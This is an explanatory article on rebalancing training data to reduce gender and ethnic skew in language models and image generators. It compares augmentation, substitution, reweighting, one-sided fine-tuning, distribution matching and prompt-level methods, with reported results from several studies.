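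Imagine a collection with 100 sentences about engineers, 80 about men and 20 about women. One of them is "The engineer finished his report." A developer could do any of the following:

- Adding text: keep the sentence and add new ones about women, such as "The engineer checked her drawings."
- Counterfactual data augmentation: keep the sentence and add a copy with the gender swapped, "The engineer finished her report."
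- Counterfactual data substitution: toss a coin, and on heads replace the sentence with the swapped version.
- Reweighting: keep the sentence but make it count for less in training, while sentences about women count for more.
- Opposite skew: leave the collection alone and train the model further on new text in which almost all engineers are women.
- Neutral rewriting: remove the gender, as in "The engineer finished their report."

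The table shows the text the model would then train on. The amounts of new text are made up.

| Method | Sentences about men | Sentences about women |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 80 | 20 |
| Adding 60 sentences | 80 | 80 |
| Augmentation | 100 | 100 |
| Substitution | About 50 | About 50 |
| Reweighting | 80, each counting 0.625 times | 20, each counting 2.5 times |
| Opposite skew, 100 new sentences | 0 | 100 |
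| Neutral rewriting | 0 | 0 |

Adding text about a group does not always balance the data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes adding examples about a group from balancing, which aims for an even distribution. Adding 30 sentences instead of 60 would still leave women as only 38 percent of the engineers.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed counterfactual data augmentation in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They found that gender bias grew during ordinary training as the model's prediction error fell, and that augmentation counteracted this. The two-sided form of the method uses both the original sentences and their gender-swapped copies, while the one-sided form uses only the copies. In the example, the one-sided form would give 20 sentences about men and 80 about women, which reverses the skew instead of removing it.

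Augmentation can double the amount of text, and it makes the text statistically odd because almost every word occurs an even number of times. To avoid this, *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) proposed substitution, which swaps the gendered words in a document with a probability of one half instead of adding a swapped copy. The random choice applies to the whole document, so a character doesn't change from "he" to "she" halfway through a story.

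Reweighting leaves every sentence as it is and changes the error that training tries to reduce:

error = sum over sentences of weight × (−log probability of the sentence).

With the weights in the table, men and women each contribute 50 to the total, so predicting women half the time gives the lowest error. Resampling, which draws some sentences more often than others, has the same effect on average. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out that selecting text is an extreme case of weighting, because leaving a sentence out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

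Reweighting doesn't create odd sentences, but it needs enough existing text about the group. If only two of the 100 engineers were women, the two sentences about them would each need a weight of 25, and the model might memorise those sentences.

The idea of offsetting one skew with another is older than today's chatbots. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a machine translation method called "fighting bias with bias", which adds stereotyped adjectives to a sentence, as in "the pretty doctor", to signal that the doctor is a woman. This reduced bias in the languages tested, but it relied on another stereotype.

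### Where swapping words goes wrong

The simplest swapping programs replace words using a list of pairs, such as "man" and "woman", regardless of meaning. Early methods worked this way, using dictionaries of gender terms and rules for matching them, according to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023). Such a program would turn "The woman gave birth to twins" into "The man gave birth to twins". English pronouns are also hard to swap, because "her" can become "his" or "him" depending on its grammatical role. For example, "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him".

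Gendered words are harder to swap when they refer to a named person. If a text calls Elizabeth "she" and "queen", a simple swap produces an Elizabeth who is "he" and "king". Lu and colleagues avoided this by not swapping such words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this can strengthen a stereotype. If a text about Tom says he is a powerful executive, augmentation then adds an identical copy, and the model is trained on the association twice.

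Their solution is to swap the names as well. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by how common they are and how strongly each is associated with one gender. Pairing James with Sybil, for example, would make Sybil a new marker of male contexts because the name is so rare.

After this treatment, the measure of clustering by gender fell 49 percent for words with a strong gender association. The test used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, so it doesn't show how a model that writes stories would behave.

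Swapping can also make true sentences false. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences from news articles, including one about the US treasury secretary Timothy Geithner. The swapped version calls him Cynthia Geithner and changes "this guy" to "this feminine".

In many languages, changing one word forces others to change. The Spanish for "The German engineer is very skilled" is "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" if the engineer is a man. If "ingeniero" is changed to "ingeniera", the article and both adjectives must also change to agree with it: "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta."

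*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change to agree with it, and writes their new forms. It got about 90 percent of the Spanish forms right and 87 percent of the Hebrew ones. It handles phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer) poorly because it doesn't detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

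Training on the converted sentences reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Zmigrod and colleagues measured stereotyping by comparing the probabilities of sentences that begin with, for example, the masculine and feminine forms of "the good engineer". They did not have the models generate text.

### Counting people in Spanish and Valencian text

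Large language models can write new text about women, which avoids the problems of editing existing sentences. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language* (Derner, Fuente and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at this in Spanish, English and Valencian, a Romance language spoken in eastern Spain. The training experiment was added in the 2025 version of the paper.

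The researchers first measured the gender skew in existing text. A list of pronouns is a poor guide in Spanish because every noun has a gender, even nouns for objects, such as the feminine "mesa" (table). They therefore gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, a few worked examples and one sentence at a time. The model labeled each noun and pronoun by whether it referred to a person and whether it was masculine or feminine. The researchers then calculated the male-to-female ratio by dividing the number of masculine words for people by the number of feminine ones.

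To check the method, the researchers labelled 100 sentences in each language by hand. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90 percent for Spanish and 84 percent for Valencian on a measure that penalises missed words and wrong answers.

They then took two samples of 1,000 sentences from each of four Spanish collections:

| Collection | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament debates | 3.98 | 3.94 |
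| Web pages | 4.03 | 4.54 |
| Global Voices, a news site with volunteer translators | 4.48 | 4.39 |
| Other news | 6.04 | 5.22 |

The ratio was lower in Valencian official bulletins and parliamentary records, between 2.0 and 2.9. Derner and colleagues suggest that official documents may follow more inclusive writing conventions. The English versions of the Spanish collections had ratios between 1.1 and 3.4, but the researchers used a short word list for the English counts, so the figures are not directly comparable.

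A ratio of 4 in the Spanish results does not imply four men for every woman, partly because the method counts a masculine plural such as "profesores" as masculine even when it refers to a mixed group of teachers. Derner and colleagues defend this choice by arguing, fairly, that using the masculine alone already makes women less visible, since current guidelines prefer to name both groups ("profesores y profesoras").

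Other words distort the count in the opposite direction. "Persona" (person) and "víctima" (victim) are grammatically feminine even when they refer to men. Words with a fixed gender make up 5.8 percent of the Spanish words for people, and most of them are feminine. Leaving them out would raise the combined ratio for all eight samples from 4.6 to 5.9.

### Training on stories about women

For the training experiment, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote three 5,000-sentence sets of fictional stories in each language. One set was only about men, another was only about women, and the third alternated sentences from both kinds of story. The male-to-female ratios were roughly 100, 0.01 and 1.

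The researchers used these sets for continual pretraining of three open models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The training made fewer than 20 updates, and only to a small set of added parameters.

Each model then continued ten story openings per language, such as "A story in a hair salon tells that". The settings ranged from a senior management meeting to a wedding planning event, so that masculine and feminine stereotypes would roughly offset each other. Each continuation was about 100 tokens long, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times. The table gives the average male-to-female ratios in the output.

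| Language and model | Before training | After stories about men | After the mixed set | After stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 | 3.38 | 3.89 | 2.08 | 1.14 |
| Spanish, Qwen 2.5 | 2.81 | 3.77 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.2 | 3.03 | 4.65 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.1 | 3.21 | 6.63 | 2.82 | 0.98 |
| Valencian, Qwen 2.5 | 3.47 | 4.52 | 2.06 | 1.09 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.2 | 3.77 | 5.90 | 2.04 | 1.10 |
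| English, Llama 3.1 | 1.98 | 2.31 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| English, Qwen 2.5 | 1.49 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| English, Llama 3.2 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.01 |

Stories about men raised the ratio in all nine cases, and stories about women lowered it in all nine. Since each row starts from the same model, this is good evidence that the training text caused the change.

Training on the mixed set reduced the imbalance but never eliminated it. Feminine words made up 21 to 40 percent of the words for people before training, 26 to 43 percent after training on the mixed set, and 47 to 51 percent after training on the stories about women. A set skewed the other way can cancel the old pattern, which a small mixed set only dilutes.

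Only Llama 3.1 in Valencian produced more feminine words than masculine ones on average, with a masculine-to-feminine ratio of 0.98. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.07, so this is not evidence of a real surplus of women. In English, the same model averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so feminine words probably outnumbered masculine ones in some runs.

Training on stories about women left the ratios near 1 because the training was so short. The training set had about 100 feminine words for every masculine one, so a model that learned it thoroughly would write almost entirely about women. Derner and colleagues say they chose the training settings by trial and stopped early to avoid repetitive output. They do not give ratios for longer runs, which would have shown whether the models overshoot.

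The ratios also combine all ten settings, so a model that put only women in the hair salon and only men in the management meeting could still score 1. Because the method counts words, a story that calls one woman "she" ten times outweighs a story that mentions three men once each. The experiment therefore shows a large shift in how often the models refer to women, but it doesn't show how many characters are women or whether the stereotypes weakened.

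Using GPT-4o to write the stories could introduce other biases. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) warns that a model can pick up social biases from text that another model wrote. If GPT-4o tends to give women certain jobs or personalities, models trained on its stories may copy that tendency along with the higher number of women.

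Gross, Krenn and colleagues showed in *Analysing Effects of Inducing Gender Bias in Language Models* that further training can also change portrayal. They used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a missing word in a sentence rather than writing text. They trained one copy on about 1.9 million of the most sexist comments from a set of Reddit forums about men's grievances, and another on the same number of the least sexist comments.

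The researchers then had the models complete phrases such as "women are" and counted the insulting or hostile words that appeared for only one gender. The original BERT produced 10 such words for women and 12 for men. The copy trained on the less sexist comments produced 13 for women and 10 for men, while the one trained on the more sexist comments produced 29 and 6.

Word frequencies in the training data do not explain everything a model does. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models whose training data used masculine forms much more often than feminine ones. None closely followed the gender balance of individual terms in that data. Word counts can suggest where a skew comes from, but a training experiment is a much better test.

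### Earlier experiments with small edited sets

Derner and colleagues were surprised that so little text could have such an effect, but one earlier study had used even less. That study and another from 2024 aimed to make the text neutral, not to include more women.

Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, trained BERT on as few as ten passages. They looked for passages where the model had a strong preference between a male word and its female counterpart, then edited the gendered words. One version replaced "he" with "they", and another used a phrase such as "he or she", with the pronouns in random order.

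The results were tested on StereoSet, which presents a sentence with a gap and three ways to fill it: a stereotyped word, a word that goes against the stereotype and a meaningless word. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped word to the one that goes against the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one, so 100 is ideal.

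With the "he or she" method, the stereotype score fell from 60.3 to 59.4 with ten passages and to 58.0 with 100. The language modelling score fell by more, from 84.2 to 80.3 with ten passages and to 78.7 with 100. Thakur and colleagues call the reduction in bias significant, but the 0.9-point drop with ten passages is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On CrowS-Pairs, a second test of stereotypes where 50 is again ideal, the score fell from 57.3 to 54.6 with ten passages.

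The editing was also crude, changing "She needs a gynaecologist" to "Either he or she needs a gynaecologist." Thakur and colleagues advise against applying the method to a whole training dataset.

In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) compiled 692 pairs of gendered words and neutral replacements, such as "chairman" and "chairperson", and used them to edit training text. In one version they also changed "he" and "she" to "they", so "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters". They fine-tuned GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, on about 514,000 tokens of this text.

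The results depended on the model and the test. All three models improved on CrowS-Pairs, and RoBERTa's score went from 60.2 to 49.0 in the best case. But on a test built from Reddit comments, Phi-1.5 became more biased in every version of the training.

Bartl and Leavy also had the models complete sentences about men and women and counted hurtful words in the completions. GPT-2's share of hurtful completions fell from 14 percent to about 10 percent in the best case, while Phi-1.5's rose from 8 percent to between 8.4 and 12.3 percent. The study did not test whether the training harmed the models' other abilities.

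Neutral rewriting suits a company that wants its job adverts to say "firefighter" instead of "fireman", but it is a poor way to raise the share of women in stories. That measure usually excludes characters without a gender, so a model could write about fewer men without writing about any more women.

### Swapping in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence on swapping, although they test how models handle sentences rather than whom the models put in stories. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped pronouns in pretraining documents about stereotyped occupations. The researchers compared the models' accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype with their accuracy on sentences that contradict it. Swapping narrowed the gap in models of two sizes, for both male and female stereotypes. The effect was larger in the one-billion-parameter model, which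 was more biased to begin with.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests augmentation from the start of pretraining, using small models that take little compute to train. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy, which made the dataset about 59 percent larger. Bias grew steadily in ordinary training, and augmentation prevented this growth.

As a control, the researchers also trained models on a collection with the same number of extra sentences, but copied at random and without swapping. Bias fell only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the gender balance, not the extra text.

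Hossain and colleagues tested swapping on models that had already finished pretraining. They trained BERT and several related models further on 6,000 to 7,000 news sentences, half of them swapped copies. To measure bias, they hid the pronoun in sentences such as "He dreams of being a good engineer" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she":

score = mean over occupations of | mean over sentences of log₂(probability of "he" / probability of "she") |.

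A score of zero means the two pronouns are equally likely for every occupation. In the basic version of BERT, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08. This means one pronoun was typically 2.4 times as likely as the other before training and 1.06 times as likely afterwards. For "his" and "her", the factor fell from 5.7 to 1.3. The researchers report that the models performed as well as before on other language tasks.

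These are large reductions, but the test favoured the method because the training sentences all came from a search for the same 60 occupations that appear in the test. The results don't show whether a model trained on sentences about engineers and nurses would also become more even about pilots.

### The cost to fluency and variety

Swapped sentences can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, because they are less natural than the text it learned from. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, measured this cost and tried to reduce it. After swapping the gendered words, they had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30 percent of sentences that the smaller model found most ambiguous and trained it on the rest. The scores are from StereoSet:

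| Model and training | Stereotype score (50 is ideal) | Language modelling score (100 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no further training | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT, swapping and rewriting | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, no further training | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, swapping and rewriting | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language quality by more than 11 points and improved its stereotype score by only 1.4 points. Rewriting recovered most of the loss in both models and slightly improved the stereotype scores, but it requires a second, larger model, whose own biases could enter the text.

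The drawbacks of augmentation may depend on when the training takes place. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, models trained on augmented data were slower to learn some grammar at first, but they nearly caught up after longer training. The random copies caused the same slowdown, which suggests that repetition caused it rather than the swapped genders.

Derner and colleagues measured how much the generated stories differed from one another in meaning, but did not test fluency or other abilities. Higher scores mean more variety. The Spanish and Valencian models' scores fell from 0.75–0.77 to 0.70–0.72 after training on stories about women, while the English models' scores hardly changed. Training on stories about men reduced variety by about as much, so the likely cause is the narrow range of GPT-4o's stories. Much longer training lowered the score to between 0.5 and 0.6.

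Parihar and colleagues also looked at which gendered words GPT-2 was most likely to use next. Among the top 20, the original model most often had 13 female words and 7 male ones, and after swapping it had 12 and 8. They describe this as a reduced skew towards men, but by this count the model had favoured women and moved slightly towards men. Two-sided swapping moves a model towards an even split whichever gender it favours, whereas training on stories about women would have made this model's imbalance worse.

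## Counterbalancing data in image generators

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so a developer who wants it to show more women engineers has to choose both the pictures and their captions. Most experiments on this used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that anyone can download and retrain. Newer generators have long outperformed it, but it remains the best-documented case because companies rarely publish such experiments on their own systems.

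### Fine-tuning on pictures and captions

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a second network that uses those numbers to remove noise from a picture. To train it, the software takes a captioned picture, adds some random noise and has the network predict the noise. The error is

error = average over the picture of (added noise − predicted noise)².

Training reduces this error, after which the network can turn pure noise into a new picture step by step.

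Fine-tuning repeats the process on a smaller collection, which might contain 100 pictures captioned "a photo of a doctor", half of them of women. When a picture is almost all noise, it doesn't show whether the doctor is a man or a woman, so the network keeps its error low by making a prediction that accounts for both. Over many random starts, it should then produce men and women in roughly the same proportions as the collection.

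If the captions of the women say "a photo of a female doctor", however, the word "female" already explains why the picture shows a woman. Training is then likely to have less effect on how the network responds to the word "doctor" alone.

### Diversity fine-tuning

Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of caption in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*. They wrote a template with slots for shot type, age group, ethnicity, gender, profession, clothing and location. With 57 ethnicities, 170 professions, three age groups, three genders and a few options for the other slots, it allows just over a million combinations.

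GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rewrote the template's output as about 89,000 prompts with more detail and varied settings and camera positions. SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then made one picture from each. The prompts were split about evenly between men and women, and only 596, less than 1 percent, described a non-binary person.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on these pictures, so SDXL was learning from its own output. They trained each model once with the person's ethnicity and gender in the captions and once without. Each model then made ten pictures for each of 340 prompts that didn't mention ethnicity or gender.

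BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, labelled the results. Its labels matched human labels 99.9 percent of the time for gender but only 63.4 percent of the time for skin tone, so the skin-tone figures are rough.

| Model and captions | Women (%) | Women per man | Light / medium / dark skin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, before | 31 | 0.45 | 81 / 2 / 18 |
| Captions with gender and ethnicity | 47 | 0.89 | 57 / 12 / 32 |
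| Captions without them | 61 | 1.57 | 61 / 21 / 18 |
| SDXL, before | 32 | 0.46 | 91 / 1 / 8 |
| Captions with gender and ethnicity | 31 | 0.45 | 85 / 2 / 14 |
| Captions without them | 38 | 0.61 | 74 / 14 / 12 |

In both models, the share of women rose more when the captions left out gender. SDXL's share barely changed when the captions mentioned gender, as one would expect if the word "woman" accounted for the women in the pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5's share rose 16 percentage points even with captions that mentioned gender, and Esposito and colleagues do not explain why the models differed.

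### What a 97.7 percent improvement means

The paper's headline gains for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are 97.7 percent for gender and 150 percent for skin tone. Both are increases in a ratio called disparate impact. For gender,

disparate impact = share of women / share of men.

A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias, which for two genders means fewer than 44 percent women. With captions that named gender, the ratio rose 97.7 percent, from 0.45 to 0.89, while the share of women rose from 31 to 47 percent.

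The skin-tone figure is the ratio of dark-skinned to light-skinned people, which rose from 0.22 to 0.55. For SDXL, the reported gains are 32.6 percent for gender and 100 percent for skin tone. The 100 percent gain raised the skin-tone ratio from 0.08 to only 0.16, which still left about six light-skinned people for every dark-skinned one.

A percentage gain of this kind doesn't show whether a model reached its target, because the ratio of women to men keeps rising after the model passes parity. When the captions left gender out, Stable Diffusion 1.5's ratio rose from 0.45 to 1.57, a gain of 249 percent. Its images then showed 61 percent women, and the ratio of men to women was 0.64, which fails the same rule in the other direction. Esposito and colleagues sensibly call the 47 percent version more balanced and take their headline figure from it.

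The share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images was 3 percentage points below parity with one set of captions and 11 points above it with the other, although about half the training pictures showed women in both cases. SDXL was at least 12 points below parity. All these shares pool the 340 prompts, so a surplus of women among nurses could hide a deficit among plumbers.

The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on smaller sets that BLIP-2 had sorted by skin tone:

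| Training pictures | Light (%) | Medium (%) | Dark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81 | 2 | 18 |
| 11,900, dark skin only | 13 | 6 | 81 |
| 11,900, medium skin only | 66 | 32 | 1 |
| 11,900, light skin only | 82 | 12 | 6 |
| 35,600, equal numbers of each | 39 | 26 | 34 |

Training only on people with dark skin almost exactly reversed the original imbalance. Training only on people with medium skin increased that group's representation but nearly removed people with dark skin, who had also been underrepresented. The equal mix came much closer to parity than any of the sets limited to one skin tone.

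In the language-model experiment by Derner and colleagues, training on one-sided data did not overshoot, possibly because it lasted fewer than 20 updates. Esposito and colleagues list 3,000 updates for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

BLIP-2 both sorted the training pictures and judged the results, so the models could have learned some of its labelling errors. But the rise from 18 to 81 percent is too large for labelling errors alone to explain.

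The fine-tuning did not obviously harm the pictures. In 64 percent of side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the faces from the version with 61 percent women. Some pictures had a waxy finish or features that spread from one object to another, a flaw the researchers trace to SDXL.

### Reweighting after a filter

A developer can also rebalance its training data without adding images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this in 2022 for its image generator DALL-E 2, to fix a problem its own safety work had caused.

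OpenAI had used automatic classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data. To check the effect, it trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version showed more men than women, and the second showed almost only men.

Caption counts supported this, as the filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50 to 48 percent of their combined total, so the average shift was much smaller than the one for chief executives. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers might be biased.

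Reweighting can correct imbalances in image data, as it can in text. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half the cat pictures and three quarters of the dog pictures from a collection with equal numbers of each. Each remaining dog picture must then count twice as much as each remaining cat picture to restore the balance.

To avoid choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered collection. Each picture's weight was

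weight = probability that it came from the full collection / probability that it came from the filtered one.

If the classifier estimates an 80 percent chance that a picture came from the full collection, the picture gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple, because a very accurate one would have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that had become rarer after filtering.

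With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions were both within about 1 percent of their original values. This is good evidence that the weights corrected the imbalance in the captions, but OpenAI doesn't report the proportions of women and men in generated images. It says only that the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI examined.

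The weights were set to match the original collection, which already led the model to show more men as chief executives. Reweighting towards gender parity would need different weights. Later in 2022, OpenAI added a separate technique that acts on prompts describing a person without specifying race or gender, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

### Training towards a stated share

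In all these methods, the developer sets the mix of training data and finds out afterwards what the model produces. Shen and colleagues instead compare the pictures the model generates during training with a target and correct the difference. Their method doesn't require a new collection of balanced pictures.

One round of training works as follows:

1. The model makes a batch of pictures for one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a plumber, a person".
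2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group.
3. The software draws a random set of labels from the target distribution, one per picture, and assigns them so that the pictures need to change as little as possible.
4. It repeats the draw many times (or calculates the average directly) and gives each picture the label it receives most often.
5. Training pushes each picture towards its label, but leaves it alone if the label varied too much between draws.

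The quantity that training reduces is

alignment loss = (1/N) × sum over confident pictures of −log(probability of the assigned group),

where N is the number of pictures in the batch.

Suppose the target is 50 percent women and two of ten plumbers look like women. Those two will almost always receive the label "woman". The next most feminine-looking face will receive it in about 95 percent of draws, the one after that in 83 percent, and the fifth in 62 percent. If the software ignores labels that a face receives in less than 80 percent of draws, it pushes two of the men towards looking like women and leaves the borderline cases alone. If a later batch contained eight women, the same rule would push two of them towards looking like men.

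This correction in both directions is the main advantage over a fixed set of pictures of women. Extra loss terms keep the faces realistic and the rest of the picture close to what the original model would have made from the same noise.

The generator makes a picture through a chain of noise-removal steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. Calculating exactly how a parameter affects the final picture requires multiplying these dependencies together, which produces enormous and erratic values. In a test with this calculation, the error had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. Shen and colleagues solved the problem by treating each step's input as fixed and giving all the steps equal weight.

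They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The target was equal shares of two genders and of four racial groups: Asian, Black, Indian, and a combined group of White, Middle Eastern and Latino people. They measured the gap between groups, which for gender is

gap = |share of women − share of men|.

For race, it is the average difference over all pairs of groups, which can be at most 0.5. The table gives averages over the test occupations.

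| Training target | Gender gap | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Equal genders | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Equal racial groups | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Equal combinations of both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A gender gap of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.23 to about 62 to 38. Part of the remaining gap is due to chance, because even a perfectly balanced model would have an average gap of about 0.10 with the 60 pictures per occupation used in the gender test. The measure has no sign, so a low average doesn't show which gender appears more often in each occupation.

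Correcting only for race made the gender gap slightly larger, so a developer can't assume that reducing one gap will reduce another. The improvement was also smaller when prompts differed from those used in training. For 40 real captions such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the model trained on both characteristics reduced the gender gap from 0.60 to 0.32 but the racial gap only from 0.39 to 0.30.

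For age, the target was 75 percent young and 25 percent old, with the two groups divided at about age 40. Training raised the average share of old people only from 20.2 to 24.8 percent. The drop in variation between occupations is better evidence of the training's effect. The standard deviation fell from 26 points to 9. The original model had shown every senator as old, for example. Shen and colleagues also applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, so that the model couldn't meet it by making White women young and Black men old.

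A model retrained using a classifier can make faces that the classifier assigns to one gender and people would assign to the other. This sometimes happened when the researchers retrained the noise-removing network instead of the text encoder, so they recommend retraining the encoder.

*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retested this method with its own prompts. On a similar measure, the gender gap fell from 0.73 to 0.38, a smaller improvement than Shen and colleagues had found. *LightFair*'s own method reduced the gap to 0.30.

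LightFair adjusts the text encoder so that the embedding of "doctor" is equally far from the embeddings of pictures of male and female doctors. Han and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, equal distances lead to equal shares of male and female doctors in the generated images. They also say that changing one setting adapts the method to unequal targets. The remaining gap shows that the assumptions hold only roughly in practice.

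### Choosing who appears when the picture is made

The developer can also leave the image generator unchanged and decide who should appear each time someone enters a prompt. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, describe the output as a mixture:

P(picture | prompt) = sum over groups of P(group | prompt) × P(picture | prompt, group).

The share of images that show each group, P(group | prompt), normally depends on what the generator has learned. FairT2I replaces these shares with chosen ones. A language model first lists the characteristics that the prompt leaves open. FairT2I then draws a group at random according to the chosen shares and adds it to the prompt, for example "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

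The shares can be equal, follow labour statistics or fall somewhere between. A temperature setting controls this, as in language model sampling, and higher values make the shares more equal.

According to *Newer Is Not Fairer*, women are 31 percent of US chief executives. The method would therefore specify a woman 31 percent of the time at temperature 1, about 40 percent at temperature 2, and almost 50 percent at very high temperatures.

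Sakurai and Sato tested only equal shares, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 210 pictures per occupation. They classified each person by finding the most similar pictures in a reference set. Without the method, about 86 percent of the chief executives pictured were White men. When GPT-4o listed the characteristics, no combination of gender and ethnicity exceeded 14 percent.

The results for nurses depended heavily on the language model. In the original pictures, the five most common groups were all women and made up 95 percent of the nurses. With GPT-4o's lists, at least 45 percent of the nurses were men. With lists from DeepSeek-V3, another language model, the five most common groups were again all women and made up 94 percent, but the share of multiracial women rose from 10 to 49 percent.

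Sakurai and Sato call the DeepSeek result overcorrection. That label fits the ethnic mix better than the gender balance, which the method failed to correct. For some occupations, DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender, so a random draw from the list couldn't select another.

Adding characteristics can also make a picture match the user's request less closely. Twenty people rated how well pictures of occupations matched their prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o's lists, while the diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92.

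In *PreciseDebias* (2024), Clemmer, Ding and Feng trained a language model to rewrite prompts so that each group appears at a stated rate, instead of using a random draw. They measured how often each group appeared in the rewritten prompts, then trained the model on more examples of any group below its target, with stronger training for larger gaps. They repeated this until the gaps were small. The generator then showed the requested ethnicity in 97.6 percent of the pictures checked.

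The rewriting model can use context. When a prompt described a construction worker next to a white truck, the model varied the worker's ethnicity, whereas a simple word search treated "white" as describing the worker and left the prompt unchanged. However, Clemmer and colleagues calculated the rates over all prompts together, so they don't show whether each occupation matched the target.

The simplest intervention is to ask for diversity in the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral prompts with prompts that included diversity instructions. The table gives the share of women without and with the instructions.

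| Generator | Software engineers (%) | Nurses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 60 → 100 | 30 → 29 |
| Imagen 4 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 40 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0 → 43 | 100 → 100 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Grok-2 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Each share comes from at most ten pictures, so small changes mean little. But a generator with a true share of 50 percent would rarely produce nine or ten women out of ten, so the overshoot among engineers is probably real for at least some of the models. In three of the generators, the instructions added women engineers but no male nurses. An instruction to be diverse doesn't specify a target share, and each model responded differently.

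### Which methods can aim at a number

A developer can aim for a specific share if the method uses that number to decide how much to correct. Otherwise, the developer can only choose a direction, check the result and try again.

| Method | Can the developer state a share? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided pictures (Esposito and colleagues) | No | Dark skin went from 18 to 81 percent |
| Balanced pictures (Esposito and colleagues) | Only for the training data | 31 to 61 percent women, depending on model and captions |
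| Reweighting (OpenAI) | Only for the training data | Caption words returned to within about 1 percent |
| Distribution matching (Shen and colleagues) | Yes, for the output | 24.8 percent old people with a target of 25 |
| Drawing groups at random (Sakurai and Sato) | Yes, for the prompts | Worked for chief executives but failed for nurses with one language model |
| Trained rewriting (Clemmer and colleagues) | Yes, for the prompts in total | Pictures showed the requested ethnicity 97.6 percent of the time |
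| Diversity instructions (Raza and colleagues) | No | 30 to 100 percent women among software engineers |

Distribution matching is the only method here that compares generated pictures with the target during training. Adding randomly chosen groups to the prompt is the most precise method in principle, because the developer sets the odds directly and can change them without retraining. But it requires a complete list of groups and a generator that follows the added words.

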